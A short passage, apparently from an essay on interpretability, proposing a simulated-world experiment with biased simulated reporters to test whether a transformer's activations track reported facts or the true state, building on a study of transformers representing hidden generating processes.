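The most informative test would use a simulated world in which researchers know all the facts. An experiment by Shai and colleagues came close to this. Their transformers learned to represent hidden processes that the tokens never showed directly, which is good evidence that a network trained on sequences can represent what produced them. However, those processes generated the tokens directly, whereas people write real text, and they omit things and make mistakes.

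Researchers could add simulated reporters who all distort one fact in the same way, and give the network a few direct measurements of that fact. They could then check whether the activations track the reports or the true state of the simulated world. If the activations seemed to track the true state, researchers could alter that part of the activations and see whether the network's answers changed as the rules of the simulated world require.
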